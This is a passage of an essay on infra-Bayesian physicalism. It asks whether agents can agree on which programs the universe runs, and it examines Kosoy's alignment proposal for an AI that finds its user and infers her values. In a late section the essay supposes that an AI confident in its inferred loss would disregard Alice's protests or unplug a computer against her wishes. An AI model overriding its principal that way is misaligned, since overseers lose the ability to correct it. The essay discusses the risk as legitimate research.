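But each event belongs to one agent's collection. Probabilities and values relate the robot's event "the lamp is on" to its other events, and the agent with the microphone has its own collection. The axioms don't determine which event in one collection, if any, corresponds to "the lamp is on" in the other. Matching probabilities and values wouldn't be enough to identify it, because unrelated events can share both. Even a complete record of an agent's preferences might not determine its beliefs. Herrmann and colleagues note that under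 Bolker's theorem, different sets of probabilities can fit the same preferences unless one adds further conditions.

Mathematics is the exception, because two logical inductors that use the same axioms put prices on the same sentences. Their prices both approach $1 for every theorem and $0 for every sentence the axioms refute, but the inductors can disagree forever about sentences the axioms leave open, such as whether a certain program never halts. The beliefs these agents can compare without a translation are therefore largely about computations, which Kosoy and Appel chose as the common domain for all beliefs and values. For lamps and people, Demski's view still needs an account of what would make two agents' beliefs or values about the same thing.

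## Whether different observers agree on which programs are running

Two agents can compare beliefs about computations without translating between them only if the beliefs are about the same facts. Kosoy and Appel's proposal therefore requires a program's output to be the same for everyone. It also requires an observer-independent fact about which programs the universe runs, which is much harder to defend.

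### Programs that never stop

The robot and its neighbour with the microphone can check an output by running the program. If they get different answers, at least one of them has made a mistake. A program that never stops gives them no output to check, but Kosoy and Appel's computational universes assign it one anyway. When Filan suggested a program that reports whether the Riemann hypothesis (a famous unproved claim in number theory) is true, Kosoy replied that no single program does this. A program can check the claim up to some finite limit, or it can search for a counterexample, stopping if it finds one and otherwise running forever.

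Suppose the claim is true, so the search never ends. Under the robot's hypothesis, the lamp is on if the search program outputs 1 and off if it outputs 0. The neighbour's hypothesis reverses this. When the lamp comes on, the robot concludes that the output is 1 and the neighbour concludes that it is 0. Both count the program as running, and no calculation can correct either of them. Kosoy has argued that agents cannot learn hypotheses about such programs. A hypothesis that sets a time limit for the program to finish is false, and no amount of testing is enough to learn one that sets no limit.

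The agents can avoid the problem by listing only programs with a time limit, such as one that reports whether the search has found a counterexample within a billion steps. These programs always stop, so anyone can check their outputs. But the agents then cannot directly state a belief about the endless search as a whole. This would trouble Demski more than Kosoy, who is wary of claims about completed infinities.

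### Which programs to list

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lets a theorist choose the list of programs, since it only needs to include the computations that matter for the problem. In toy examples, the list may contain only the agent's own program with its inputs. But if the robot and the neighbour each list only their own program, they have no more in common than they had with frames and sounds. They need a shared list, or two lists whose relationship they both know.

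Observers also have to agree on how detailed a program's output is. Suppose one program simulates a woman pricked by a needle and outputs a single bit for whether she cries out, while another runs the same simulation and outputs the complete state of her brain. A friend who knows her well can work out the single bit from her character, so the first program counts as running even though nobody has simulated a brain. The friend's knowledge doesn't determine the second program's output. If observers want "this program is running" to mean that somebody is having the experience, they need to use the program that outputs the brain state.

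Suppose both lists are infinite. The robot's programs output the bits $b_1, b_2, b_3, \ldots$, and the neighbour's *n*th program outputs 1 if the first *n* of those bits contain an odd number of 1s. Each agent can calculate any entry on the other's list from finitely many entries on its own, so the lists contain the same information. In 2023, Kosoy proposed that the bridge transform for infinite lists needs extra structure, under which a translation is acceptable only if each entry on either list is connected to finitely many on the other. The translation between these two lists fails this test in one direction, because changing $b_1$ changes every entry on the neighbour's list.

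### Facts that seem to depend on the believer

Suppose the robot is certain that a program *P* outputs 1. Let *F* be the set of computational universes in which it does. Kosoy and Appel's results then imply

$$\operatorname{supp}\Theta \subseteq F \times \Phi \;\Rightarrow\; \operatorname{supp}\mathrm{Br}(\Theta) \subseteq \mathrm{el}\,F \times \Phi$$

so *P* counts as running under the robot's belief simply because the robot is sure of its output, as 2 + 2 did earlier. The neighbour hasn't calculated *P* and knows of nothing that depends on it, so under its belief *P* may not be running. Kosoy and Appel asked whether manifest facts are then only a matter of what each agent knows.

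They gave a tentative reply. An agent is part of the physical universe, so once it learns a hypothesis, the universe contains a record of what it learned. A second agent who knows that the first is a rational physicalist must agree that if the first learns *F*, then *F* is manifest.

The reply works well when the robot has run *P* and stored the output. Suppose the neighbour knows this but can't read the robot's memory. The neighbour's hypothesis includes a memory that contains 1 if *P* outputs 1 and 0 if *P* outputs 0. The bridge transform implies that *P* is certainly running, even though the neighbour doesn't know the output. The two agents agree about what runs, and the neighbour can find the output by running *P* itself. It doesn't matter when the robot ran *P*, because a physical state can be a complete history of the universe.

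But suppose the robot's designer guessed the answer and wrote a 1 into its memory. The memory would then contain a 1 whatever *P* outputs, so the neighbour, who knows where the 1 came from, has no reason to count *P* as running. The robot still does, and if the guess was wrong, it treats a falsehood as manifest. If the neighbour instead thinks the robot's memory matches the output 90% of the time, whichever output is correct, the total variation distance is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The neighbour's upper probability that *P* isn't running is then 0.2, while the robot's is zero. So the reply establishes agreement only between agents who consider each other reliable.

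It also fails for hypotheses about worlds without agents. The robot may consider a universe in which nobody exists, and its certainty about *P* makes the output manifest there too, even though no memory records it. This does no practical harm, because a world without the robot adds the same loss to every policy, but it shows that the formal notion of a manifest fact includes some of the believer's own knowledge.

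### Two agents who have learned different things

Suppose the robot has correctly learned that *P* outputs 1, and the neighbour has correctly learned that another program, *Q*, outputs 0. The table shows what each believes about which programs are running, under the original bridge transform and under the conservative one, which assumes that a program isn't running unless something in the hypothesis requires it.

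| What the agents know | Robot's belief | Neighbour's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows which program the other has run (either transform) | *P* and *Q* both run | *P* and *Q* both run |
| Neither knows about the other (original transform) | *P* runs, *Q* may or may not | *Q* runs, *P* may or may not |
| Neither knows about the other (conservative transform) | *P* runs, *Q* doesn't | *Q* runs, *P* doesn't |

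With the original transform, the beliefs in the second row are compatible. The only possibility both agents allow is the correct one, in which *P* outputs 1, *Q* outputs 0 and both run. However, compatibility is guaranteed for any two agents who both consider the true computational universe possible, because the original transform always allows that every program is running.

With the conservative transform, the agents' beliefs have no possibility in common, although neither agent is wrong about an output or about anything it has seen. If they combine their beliefs, only the contribution with zero weight everywhere remains, so every policy has an expected loss of zero. Kosoy has pointed out that valid hypotheses in the revised theory remain valid when combined, whether one keeps what both allow or what either allows, which was not always true of the original theory. The combination here is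 therefore valid, but it is useless. The change that lets an agent want a program not to run makes agreement harder, because agents now draw firm conclusions from what their hypotheses leave out. They can avoid the contradiction by pooling their hypotheses about programs and physics before applying the transform.

### Rocks, walls and calculators

If Putnam was right that a rock runs any finite computation once its states are suitably labelled, there are no facts for agents to agree on about which programs are running. The philosopher John Searle similarly claimed in 1990 that some pattern in the movements of the molecules in the wall behind him had the same structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time.

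David Chalmers answered in 1996 that such labels fit only what the rock actually did, whereas a computer running a program would also have gone through the right steps from a different starting state. He found that this requirement alone is too weak, because an object with a reliable clock and a dial can meet it for any program without inputs. He therefore also required the program's state to have separate parts that correspond to separate parts of the object. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) argues that the components of computers and brains have no built-in labels but can still implement a structured program, because the values of some components can determine how the others are organised.

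The bridge transform also relies on counterfactuals, but of a different kind from Chalmers's. Chalmers would ask what a calculator would display if somebody pressed different keys, which the laws of physics determine. According to *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*, such counterfactuals are meaningful only if the laws exist in their own right and don't merely summarise how states are related. The bridge transform uses counterfactuals about what would happen if 7 × 9 were not 63. Only the agent's hypothesis can specify that, so the bridge transform assumes the counterfactual structure that Chalmers wanted to find in the object.

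This doesn't make the transform trivial. An agent can adopt one compact theory in which a program calculates each state of the world from the last, and that theory links a great many computations to physics at once. Putnam's labels would have to be written out state by state, so a simplicity prior gives them almost no weight. Kosoy now calls infra-Bayesian physicalism "Formal Computational Realism". She compares it to ontic structural realism, the view that structure is more fundamental than objects, and holds that a theory of physics is meaningless unless combined with beliefs about computable mathematics. On this view, the links are part of the physics, and facts about which programs are running are as objective as other physical facts. But agents with different priors could still prefer different links that fit all their observations equally well.

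Agents can also disagree because they know different mathematics. Suppose program *M* multiplies two numbers and outputs 1 if the product is odd and 0 if it is even. Program *K* simulates a calculator's circuits doing the same calculation and outputs the same bit. The screen of a real calculator depends on *K*. The robot has proved that *M* and *K* always agree, so for the robot the screen settles both outputs. The neighbour hasn't proved this and treats the outputs as unrelated. It concludes that the universe runs *K* but allows that *M* isn't running (or, with the conservative transform, is sure that it isn't). Once the robot shares its proof, the disagreement disappears. Disagreements about links that nobody can prove or test are harder to resolve.

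The transform identifies which programs the universe has run, whereas Putnam, Searle and Chalmers discussed which objects run them. Suppose someone records a calculator's spoken answer, "63", and plays it back. By Chalmers's standard the recorder isn't multiplying, because it would produce the same answer whatever keys anyone pressed. Under a hypothesis that traces the recording to the calculator, the recording depends on the product, so the universe has run the multiplication program. The transform doesn't specify whether the calculator or the recorder ran it. Agents can therefore agree on everything the physicalist theory covers without agreeing on which objects are computers.

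### What agreement theorems require

An agreement theorem gives conditions under which two agents must hold the same belief. The best-known one, which Robert Aumann proved in 1976, concerns two Bayesians who start from the same prior and receive different evidence. If their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge (each knows them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on), the probabilities are equal, even if the two haven't shared their evidence.

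For example, someone hides one of four equally likely cards, numbered 1 to 4. The robot can see whether the number is at most 2, and the neighbour hears a beep only if the card is 4. Both know how this works. The card is 1, and they discuss the probability that it is 1 or 4.

1. The robot knows that the card is 1 or 2, so it announces 1/2. It would have announced the same for 3 or 4, so the neighbour learns nothing.
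2. The neighbour heard no beep, so the card is 1, 2 or 3, and it announces 1/3.
3. The robot now knows that there was no beep. It still considers 1 and 2 equally likely and repeats 1/2. If it had seen a high number, it would now know that the card is 3 and would announce 0.
4. The neighbour works this out, concludes that the card is 1 or 2, and also announces 1/2.

The theorem doesn't carry over to imprecise beliefs if agents condition each distribution separately. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and independently sets a hidden switch to on or off, with a probability that neither agent knows. The robot learns only whether they match, meaning heads with on or tails with off. The neighbour learns nothing and gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2. If they match, the robot's probability of heads is the unknown probability that the switch is on, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The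 range is the same if they don't match. So each agent can predict the other's belief, and both started from the same credal set, but they still disagree however often they tell each other their beliefs. Kosoy and Appel's agents update differently, but their updated beliefs depend partly on their losses in the cases the evidence ruled out. Two of these agents with different losses could therefore report different figures from identical evidence.

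Aumann's agents also know all of mathematics, so they never disagree about a program's output. Physicalist agents can disagree about a program's output as well as about physics.

Results on the merging of opinions drop the common prior. The agents start with different priors but see the same growing stream of evidence, and they come to agree in the limit. Zaffora Blando (2022), in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, describes a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins as probably the most prominent of these. It needs one prior, μ, to be absolutely continuous with respect to the other, ν:

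$$\mu(S) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \nu(S) > 0 \quad \text{for every event } S$$

If this holds, then with μ-probability 1 the agent with prior ν will eventually assign nearly the same probabilities as the agent with prior μ.

Suppose the robot is sure that a stream of bits comes from a fair coin. The neighbour gives this a probability of 1/4 and gives 3/4 to a coin that produces a 1 two thirds of the time. At first, the neighbour's probability that the next bit is 1 is 62.5%, against the robot's 50%. After 100 bits, half of them 1s, the neighbour's has fallen to about 50.1%. But if the neighbour had been sure of the biased coin, their predictions would never have merged, because each would have given probability 0 to the long-run frequency that the other considered certain.

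Zaffora Blando extends merging to agents whose priors a computer can calculate. Each agent regards some infinite streams of bits as random, meaning that they have no pattern from one bit to the next but obey statistical laws, such as having the right share of 1s in the long run. If every stream that is random according to μ is also random according to ν, the agent with prior ν merges with the agent with prior μ. This holds for every standard definition of randomness she considers except the weakest.

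Her results assume that the evidence eventually settles every event the agents can consider. Manifest facts don't meet this condition, because evidence can show that a program is running but never that it isn't. Two physicalist agents could come to agree about every future camera frame and still disagree about which programs run beyond the reach of their instruments.

In 2021, Kosoy and Appel listed agreement theorems for physicalist agents among the open problems they had no clear way to approach. Nobody appears to have published one since. A useful theorem would require specifying how closely two agents' priors about the links between programs and physics must match, which is difficult while the theory's prior remains undefined.

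### One quantum experiment, two results

Quantum mechanics gives a different kind of test, because copies of a single observer can see different results. In the smallest example from *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, adapted here to the robot, measuring a particle gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot sees the result and runs its left or right motor. A policy specifies a motor for each result, so there are four policies. Under the Copenhagen interpretation, the usual textbook account, exactly one result occurs.

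The physicalist calculation includes every quantity that anyone could measure on the robot and the particle together, however difficult that would be in practice. One such measurement has three outcomes, with these probabilities:

| Robot's policy | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left after either result | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left after 0, right after 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Right after 0, left after 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
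| Right after either result | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the robot's policy is to run the left motor after either result, so outcome A is certain. If the universe ran the robot's program only on result 0, the program's response to result 1 would remain open, so α would include the policy "left after 0, right after 1". The swap condition limits the weight of this possibility to at most 1/4, the probability of outcome A under that policy. The same limit applies if the universe runs the program only on result 1. If it runs the program on neither result, α also includes "right after either result", which never produces outcome A, so this possibility has no weight. This leaves at least half of the weight for the case in which both copies of the robot run, one seeing 0 and the other seeing 1.

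The post therefore describes the theory as a form of the many-worlds interpretation. Each copy sees one result, but neither has reason to deny that the other exists, since their shared hypothesis is about the universe and doesn't single out either copy. The theory matches the textbook probabilities only approximately. If the robot's loss is 0 when it sees 0 and 1 when it sees 1, the textbook expected loss is 1/2. The physicalist loss is at most 1/3, because the original theory judges a selfish agent by its luckiest copy. In a long experiment, the best achievable average losses under the two approaches converge if the agent can always get from any state to any other. They may not converge if the first result permanently traps the agent.

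In a puzzle attributed to the physicist Eugene Wigner, his friend measures a particle inside a sealed lab, and Wigner then measures the whole lab. Suppose the friend presses the left button whatever she sees. Under quantum mechanics without collapse, Wigner will get the result "plus" with probability 1. If the friend believes that her measurement collapsed the particle into one state, she expects him to get "plus" or "minus" with equal probability, so the two observers disagree about the same future event.

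This affects what the friend should do. Suppose, for illustration, that pressing the left button leads to a loss of 0 if Wigner finds "plus" and 1 if he finds "minus", while pressing the right button leads to a loss of 0.3 either way. A friend who believes in collapse expects a loss of 0.5 from always pressing left, so she always presses right. The physicalist calculation includes both observers' policies and implies that Wigner will certainly find "plus" if she always presses left. Left is therefore the better choice under this calculation, and she and Wigner agree about what he will find.

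The model also removes one way that descriptions could depend on the observer. Two physicists who describe the lab using different measurable quantities would otherwise get different beliefs about which programs run. The post's solution is to apply the transform to every finite set of quantities and keep only the contributions that every set allows, so no choice of quantities is privileged. This relies on extra detail never widening the result, which is true of the original bridge transform but not of the conservative one.

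The post uses computationalism to translate between different accounts of what exists, and defines losses in terms of which computations run. In the comments, its author contrasted this with the standard approach, in which someone picks a set of quantum worlds and then averages losses over them. The average depends on the set, which each observer has to construct from inside the universe.

The translation in these examples is very limited. The list of programs contains only the observers' own policies, and the model separates agents from environment from the start and stipulates how physics depends on each policy. Wigner and his friend agree partly because the model's author gave them the same list and the same links. According to the post, a more realistic version would list programs that calculate, for instance, single digits of quantities in quantum field theory, and it would have to exclude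 computational universes in which the same digit is both 7 and 3. It would also have to derive the dependence of physics on the agent's policy from a "theory of origin", an account of how that agent came to exist in that universe. The post suggests measuring how much the physical predictions vary with the agent's policy and how contrived the connection is, but nobody has yet made this idea precise.

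## Comparing an AI's values with a person's

Suppose Alice, who designed the robot, wants it to share her values. If both are Cartesian agents, the robot's loss is a function of motor commands and frames, and Alice's is a function of her own movements and sensations. The two functions have no inputs in common, so it makes no sense to ask whether they are equal.

### Translating through observations

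One workaround starts from a loss *L*(*w*) on states of the world, such as the number of people who have malaria. An agent that cannot observe *w* directly can use its prior to turn this into a loss on its own records *d*:

$$\tilde{L}(d) = E[L(w) \mid d]$$

For example, if the robot reads reports from a clinic, a report of five new cases might correspond to 100 expected infections in the region. Alice reads a newspaper, so her version assigns numbers to newspapers.

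*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists three problems with this method. First, learning and planning efficiently requires assumptions about the loss, and assumptions that are natural for *L* may be unreasonable for $\tilde{L}$. Second, a guarantee about $\tilde{L}$ isn't a guarantee about *L*, because the average mixes different possible worlds. If a clinic report fits a world with no infections and a world with 200 equally well, the translated loss is 100 in both. Third, comparing the robot's version with Alice's would require a joint prior over clinic reports and newspapers, and there is no natural one over every agent's observations.

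Kosoy proposed giving an agent's values their own rough model of the world, which would let a Cartesian robot care about a lamp it can't see. But an arbitrary rough model rules out some observations in advance, and the real world need not fit the categories in which someone states their values. Kosoy later found models without this fault. Still, two agents can directly compare losses defined this way only if they use the same rough model.

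### Handing over a loss on computations

A physicalist loss takes a pair (*y*, α) of program outputs and manifest facts, and these pairs don't involve anyone's camera or fingers. Two physicalist agents with the same list of programs share values if

$$L_{\text{robot}}(y,\alpha) = L_{\text{Alice}}(y,\alpha) \quad \text{for every } (y,\alpha) \in \mathrm{el}\,\Gamma$$

Alice can therefore copy her loss into the robot unchanged. Doubling every loss would not affect either agent's choices, but adding a constant could, because a contribution's total weight can be less than 1. Suppose one plan has an expected loss of 0.3 from a contribution with total weight 1, and another has an expected loss of 0.4 from a contribution with total weight 0.5. Adding 1 to the loss in every outcome raises the first to 1.3 but the second only to 0.9, which reverses their ranking.

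A selfish loss needs more care because its formula refers to its owner's program. Kosoy and Appel write it with an extra argument, as *L*(*G*; *y*, α), where *G* is the program whose experiences count. If Alice copies this formula and lets each owner fill in *G*, the robot will fill in its own program and pursue its own happiness. For the robot to pursue Alice's happiness, she must fill in her own program, *A*:

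$$L_{\text{robot}}(y,\alpha) = L(A;\, y,\alpha)$$

Two selfish people on a sinking ship might follow the same formula and still fight over the last seat in the lifeboat, so sharing a formula isn't enough to share values. Alice and the robot share values once both copies of the formula contain *A*, the text of Alice's program. But nobody has that text, so an AI would have to find it.

Under the original bridge transform, the monotonicity principle also limits which losses Alice could hand over. Kosoy and Appel considered a toy user who cares about a cellular automaton, such as the Game of Life, and argued that an AI acting on the physicalist version of that user's loss would usually produce a result close to what the user wants. One exception is a choice between destroying everything and an even worse future, although something would probably have gone terribly wrong before such a choice arose.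 Another is an AI that creates several separate worlds, because one good world can make up for any number of bad ones. An AI seeking a compromise between Alice and Bob might make a world for each, and Alice's could contain what Bob regards as atrocities.

### How well a program pursues a loss

To find Alice's program, an AI needs some way to recognise agents. Kosoy and Appel define the physicalist intelligence of a program *G* by comparing it with policies drawn at random:

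$$g(G; L) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\left[L_{\text{pol}}(\pi) \le L_{\text{pol}}(\pi_G)\right]$$

Here ξ is the distribution that the random policies are drawn from, and $\pi_G$ is the policy that the program follows. $L_{\text{pol}}$ is the worst-case expected loss from the physicalist decision rule, which also depends on a prior. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the program, the program's intelligence is 10 bits.

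Suppose Alice chooses between salad and cake on ten weekday evenings, and the random policies toss a fair coin each time. If the loss is the number of cakes, always choosing salad has an intelligence of 10 bits, because only one of the 1,024 possible sequences does as well. Choosing salad eight times gives about 4.2 bits, since 56 sequences contain at least eight salads. Choosing salad five times gives only about 0.7 bits.

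The measure applies only to programs, so it has no perfect agent like AIXI, which is uncomputable. Kosoy and Appel expect that, with no limit on how long agents live, for any finite score some program exceeds it. The program would obtain its own source code by quining and then search for a good policy by brute force. They left the proof as an open problem.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had earlier defined the intelligence of a policy as roughly its expected utility under Solomonoff's prior. Their measure treats the reward as one of the agent's observations, so it can't be used to identify other goals the agent might have.

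### Inferring a loss from behaviour

An observer can also keep the program fixed and ask which loss it pursues well. Every program is perfect by at least one standard, namely a loss of 0 for doing exactly what it does and 1 for anything else. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann used this kind of reasoning to argue that behaviour alone essentially cannot reveal a utility function. Kosoy argues the opposite. Her proposal penalises complicated losses, giving each one a weight

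$$w(L) \;\propto\; 2^{\,g(G;\,L) - K(L)}$$

where *K*(*L*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *L*.

Suppose that over ten evenings Alice eats cake on the two Fridays and salad on the other eight. A loss that counts cakes might take 3 bits to describe (the description lengths here are invented). Under this loss she has 4.2 bits of intelligence, so its weight is about 2.3. A loss that counts salads on Fridays and cakes on other days might take 9 bits. Under this one she has the full 10 bits, so its weight is 2. If these are the only candidates, their probabilities are 53% and 47%, and the observer can hardly tell whether Alice wants the Friday cake or eats it in a lapse. If a different programming language shortened the description of the Friday loss by one bit, that loss would have a probability of 64%.

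One reader pointed out that the formula could still favour the trivial loss, which is 0 if Alice acts exactly as her brain does and 1 otherwise. Suppose her brain takes 1,000 bits to describe and the random policies toss a coin for each of 5,000 decisions. The trivial loss then gives her 5,000 bits of intelligence and takes only about 1,000 bits to describe, so it can easily outweigh a sensible loss under which she sometimes makes mistakes. But Kosoy and Appel recommend drawing the random policies from a simplicity prior. A random policy then matches Alice's with a probability of about $2^{-1000}$, so the trivial loss gives her at most about 1,000 bits of intelligence, and the bits needed to describe it cancel the gain.

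An observer also can't distinguish losses that differ only after actions the agent never takes. A reader raised this in the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, and the reply was that a conjecture in the post is indeed false as stated, because one can set the utility to zero after an untaken action without changing the best policy. The reply also included some possible repairs. The ambiguity matters because a powerful AI could create situations that Alice's own choices would never have led to.

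### Finding the person to serve

Kosoy's alignment proposal combines the bridge transform with this way of inferring losses. She first called it PreDCA, for "precursor detection, classification and assistance", and had renamed it Physicalist Superimitation by 2023. Its current name appears to be computational superimitation. The AI has to work out whom it should serve and what that person wants, without being given Alice's loss.

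Under each hypothesis, the AI applies the bridge transform to find which programs the universe runs. It then uses the intelligence measure to identify agents among them. If an agent's history includes calculations on a computer, the universe must have run those calculations too. Kosoy compares this part of the history to the agent's conscious thoughts, so the test covers more than outward behaviour.

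Next, the AI looks for its precursors. An agent is a precursor if it has some policy under which the universe would never have run the AI's program. Alice qualifies because she could have decided not to build the AI. An agent that the AI creates later doesn't qualify, so the AI can't appoint a new user who is easier to please. Changing Alice's brain wouldn't help it either, because the precursor is Alice as she was before the change.

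This definition has trouble with two kinds of hypothesis. If a hypothesis is certain that Alice builds the AI, no weight remains once the AI assumes that she doesn't, so it cannot tell what would have followed. If the hypothesis leaves her decision open, Murphy can have her not build the AI, and the AI's policy then makes little difference under that hypothesis. Kosoy suggested also considering the vaguer hypotheses in the prior that are compatible with the original one. Within those, the AI would assume that Alice acts differently, then rescale the result.

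The AI then classifies its precursors as benign, malign or irrelevant. It discards any hypothesis with a malign precursor to defend against hostile simulations. Animals and earlier AI systems should count as irrelevant.

Many people besides Alice could have prevented the AI from existing, including her parents, so they are also precursors. Kosoy proposed identifying the user by how closely each precursor interacts with the AI. The AI considers how much a precursor's observations would reveal about its outputs if it briefly made them random, and how much its own observations would reveal about the precursor's actions if those were random. The user is roughly the precursor who can exchange information with the AI in both directions fastest. Alice reads the screen and types a reply within seconds, whereas news of the AI might take days to reach her cousin and prompt a response. Since the AI's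 sensors can't pick up everything Alice's brain does, Kosoy suggested setting a short time limit and choosing the agent with the strongest connection within it.

Finally, the AI attributes a loss function to the user and picks the policy that is best by that function. Its hypotheses may attribute different loss functions to her, and combining them requires a common scale. Suppose a hypothesis with weight 0.6 gives plan A a loss of 0 and plan B a loss of 1, while another with weight 0.4 gives the reverse. The average loss is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so the AI prefers A. If the second hypothesis's losses are multiplied by ten, the average for A rises to 4 and the AI prefers B. Kosoy's alternative is a vote weighted by each hypothesis's prior, which A would win on either scale.

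| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Find which programs run | Defined, in two versions |
| Decide which programs are agents | Measure defined, exact criterion open |
| Find the AI's precursors | Defined with a gap, repair sketched |
| Discard hypotheses with malign precursors | Classifier missing |
| Identify the user | Sketched |
| Attribute a loss to the user | Formula defined, accuracy conjectured |
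| Combine losses from different hypotheses | Two options sketched |
| Choose a policy | Rule defined, learning guarantee missing |

Kosoy was mainly concerned that the definition of precursors might have conceptual holes and that there was no concrete plan for the classifier. The definition depends on how agents reason about one another, and she told Filan that she didn't yet have a good way to handle this. She acknowledged that once the AI was confident it had identified its user and her loss, it would defer to her only as far as that loss required. If it had wrongly decided that Friday's cake was a lapse, Alice's protests might not change its plans. Kosoy suggested that tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning could reduce this risk, and that an extra rule could stop the AI from making catastrophic mistakes out of ignorance.

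Another reader asked whether harmful goals could arise in the procedure that updates the AI's hypotheses, where a search for malign precursors would miss them. Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm known, or at least conjectured, to converge to the correct hypothesis. That answer relies on a learning guarantee that physicalist agents don't yet have.

One critic worried that very few people understand the proposal's assumptions well enough to question them, and hoped that Kosoy and Appel would not build a superintelligent AI from it on their own authority. Kosoy, speaking for herself and her research group, CORAL, said she hopes to build one, but only after much more theoretical work and tests on scaled-down models. She would also do so only if waiting longer were infeasible because other projects were about to produce an unaligned system and refused to pause. She said CORAL would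 support a global moratorium that also applied to CORAL itself.

### Does a person have one loss?

People contradict themselves and change their minds, so a single loss may describe them badly. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls this argument from human irrationality "deeply unconvincing". Under its method, a loss can have a high weight even if Alice often fails to minimise it, so she doesn't have to be perfect. Kosoy accepts that imperfect behaviour leaves some ambiguity, but suspects that the AI could settle it arbitrarily or by some cautious rule. An arbitrary choice would be hard to defend in the cake example, since minimising the two losses requires opposite actions on Fridays. A cautious AI might keep cake in the house without serving it.

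Changes of mind are harder for the method to handle. A program's policy covers every history it could have, so the method looks for one loss that explains Alice's choices both at 20 and at 60. If she converts to a new religion at 40, under that loss the conversion must count as something she learned, a mistake, or a complicated exception, and she might reject all three descriptions.

Alice may also not value computations as such. If she wants real forests and not perfect simulations of them, a loss on computations can still approximate her preference by excluding rough simulations, which run different programs from those that describe a real forest. Her past choices will rarely have involved a perfect simulation, so the inferred loss could fit all of them. The difference between forests and perfect simulations would matter once an AI could build such simulations, and by then it would be acting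 on a loss that assigns both the same value. Kosoy replies by accepting computationalism, which helps only if Alice accepts it too.

### Shared values with different beliefs

Alice and the AI can disagree about what to do even when their losses are identical. Suppose both want a certain program not to run because it simulates a person in pain. If the AI believes that a computer in the next room is running this program and Alice doesn't, the AI will want to unplug the computer and she won't. Unplugging it would serve Alice well only if the AI is right.

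Disagreement can also distort the inference of Alice's loss, because the intelligence measure scores her policy using a prior. If she shares that prior but has never seen the computer, the measure doesn't penalise her, since her policy can only respond to what she observes. But suppose her prior rules out a computer simulating a person, while the prior in the formula gives this non-negligible probability. If she walks past the computer and leaves it on, the measure treats this as evidence that she doesn't mind the pain.

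Kosoy conjectures that a physicalist AI and its user, Alice, would come to hold compatible beliefs if they live in the same universe, can each see what the other sees, have no privileged location and start from compatible priors. A simulation detailed enough to fool the AI indefinitely would have to include a detailed Alice, who should then also take seriously the possibility of being in a simulation. The AI might therefore need no classifier for malign precursors. Kosoy adds that the conjectured theorem may also require the AI and Alice to have similar losses. That would make the argument circular, because the AI is supposed to use their agreement to acquire Alice's loss. She hopes that Löb's theorem points to a way out, since it lets certain programs that read each other's code cooperate despite a similar circularity.

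### Sharing values without a common domain

As Demski proposed, the AI could maximise the expected value of a quantity it has not calculated. Here that quantity, *X*, would be what Alice would want after full reflection. The AI would not need to state her values in terms of computations, so Alice could care about real forests. Her conversion at 40 would be further evidence about *X*.

But the axioms don't guarantee that the AI's *X* matches what Alice means. She and the AI could test the match in conversation, as two people might check that they mean the same thing by "the lamp is on". Many interpretations would pass the same tests, though, and still differ in situations that haven't come up yet. The physicalist proposal has a similar weakness, because the AI must first identify Alice's program and choose among losses that fit her behaviour about equally well. If the AI succeeds, however,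 its loss is exactly hers. Demski's framework has no common function for Alice and the AI to match, so sharing values would have to mean something weaker, such as agreeing about the choices they actually face.
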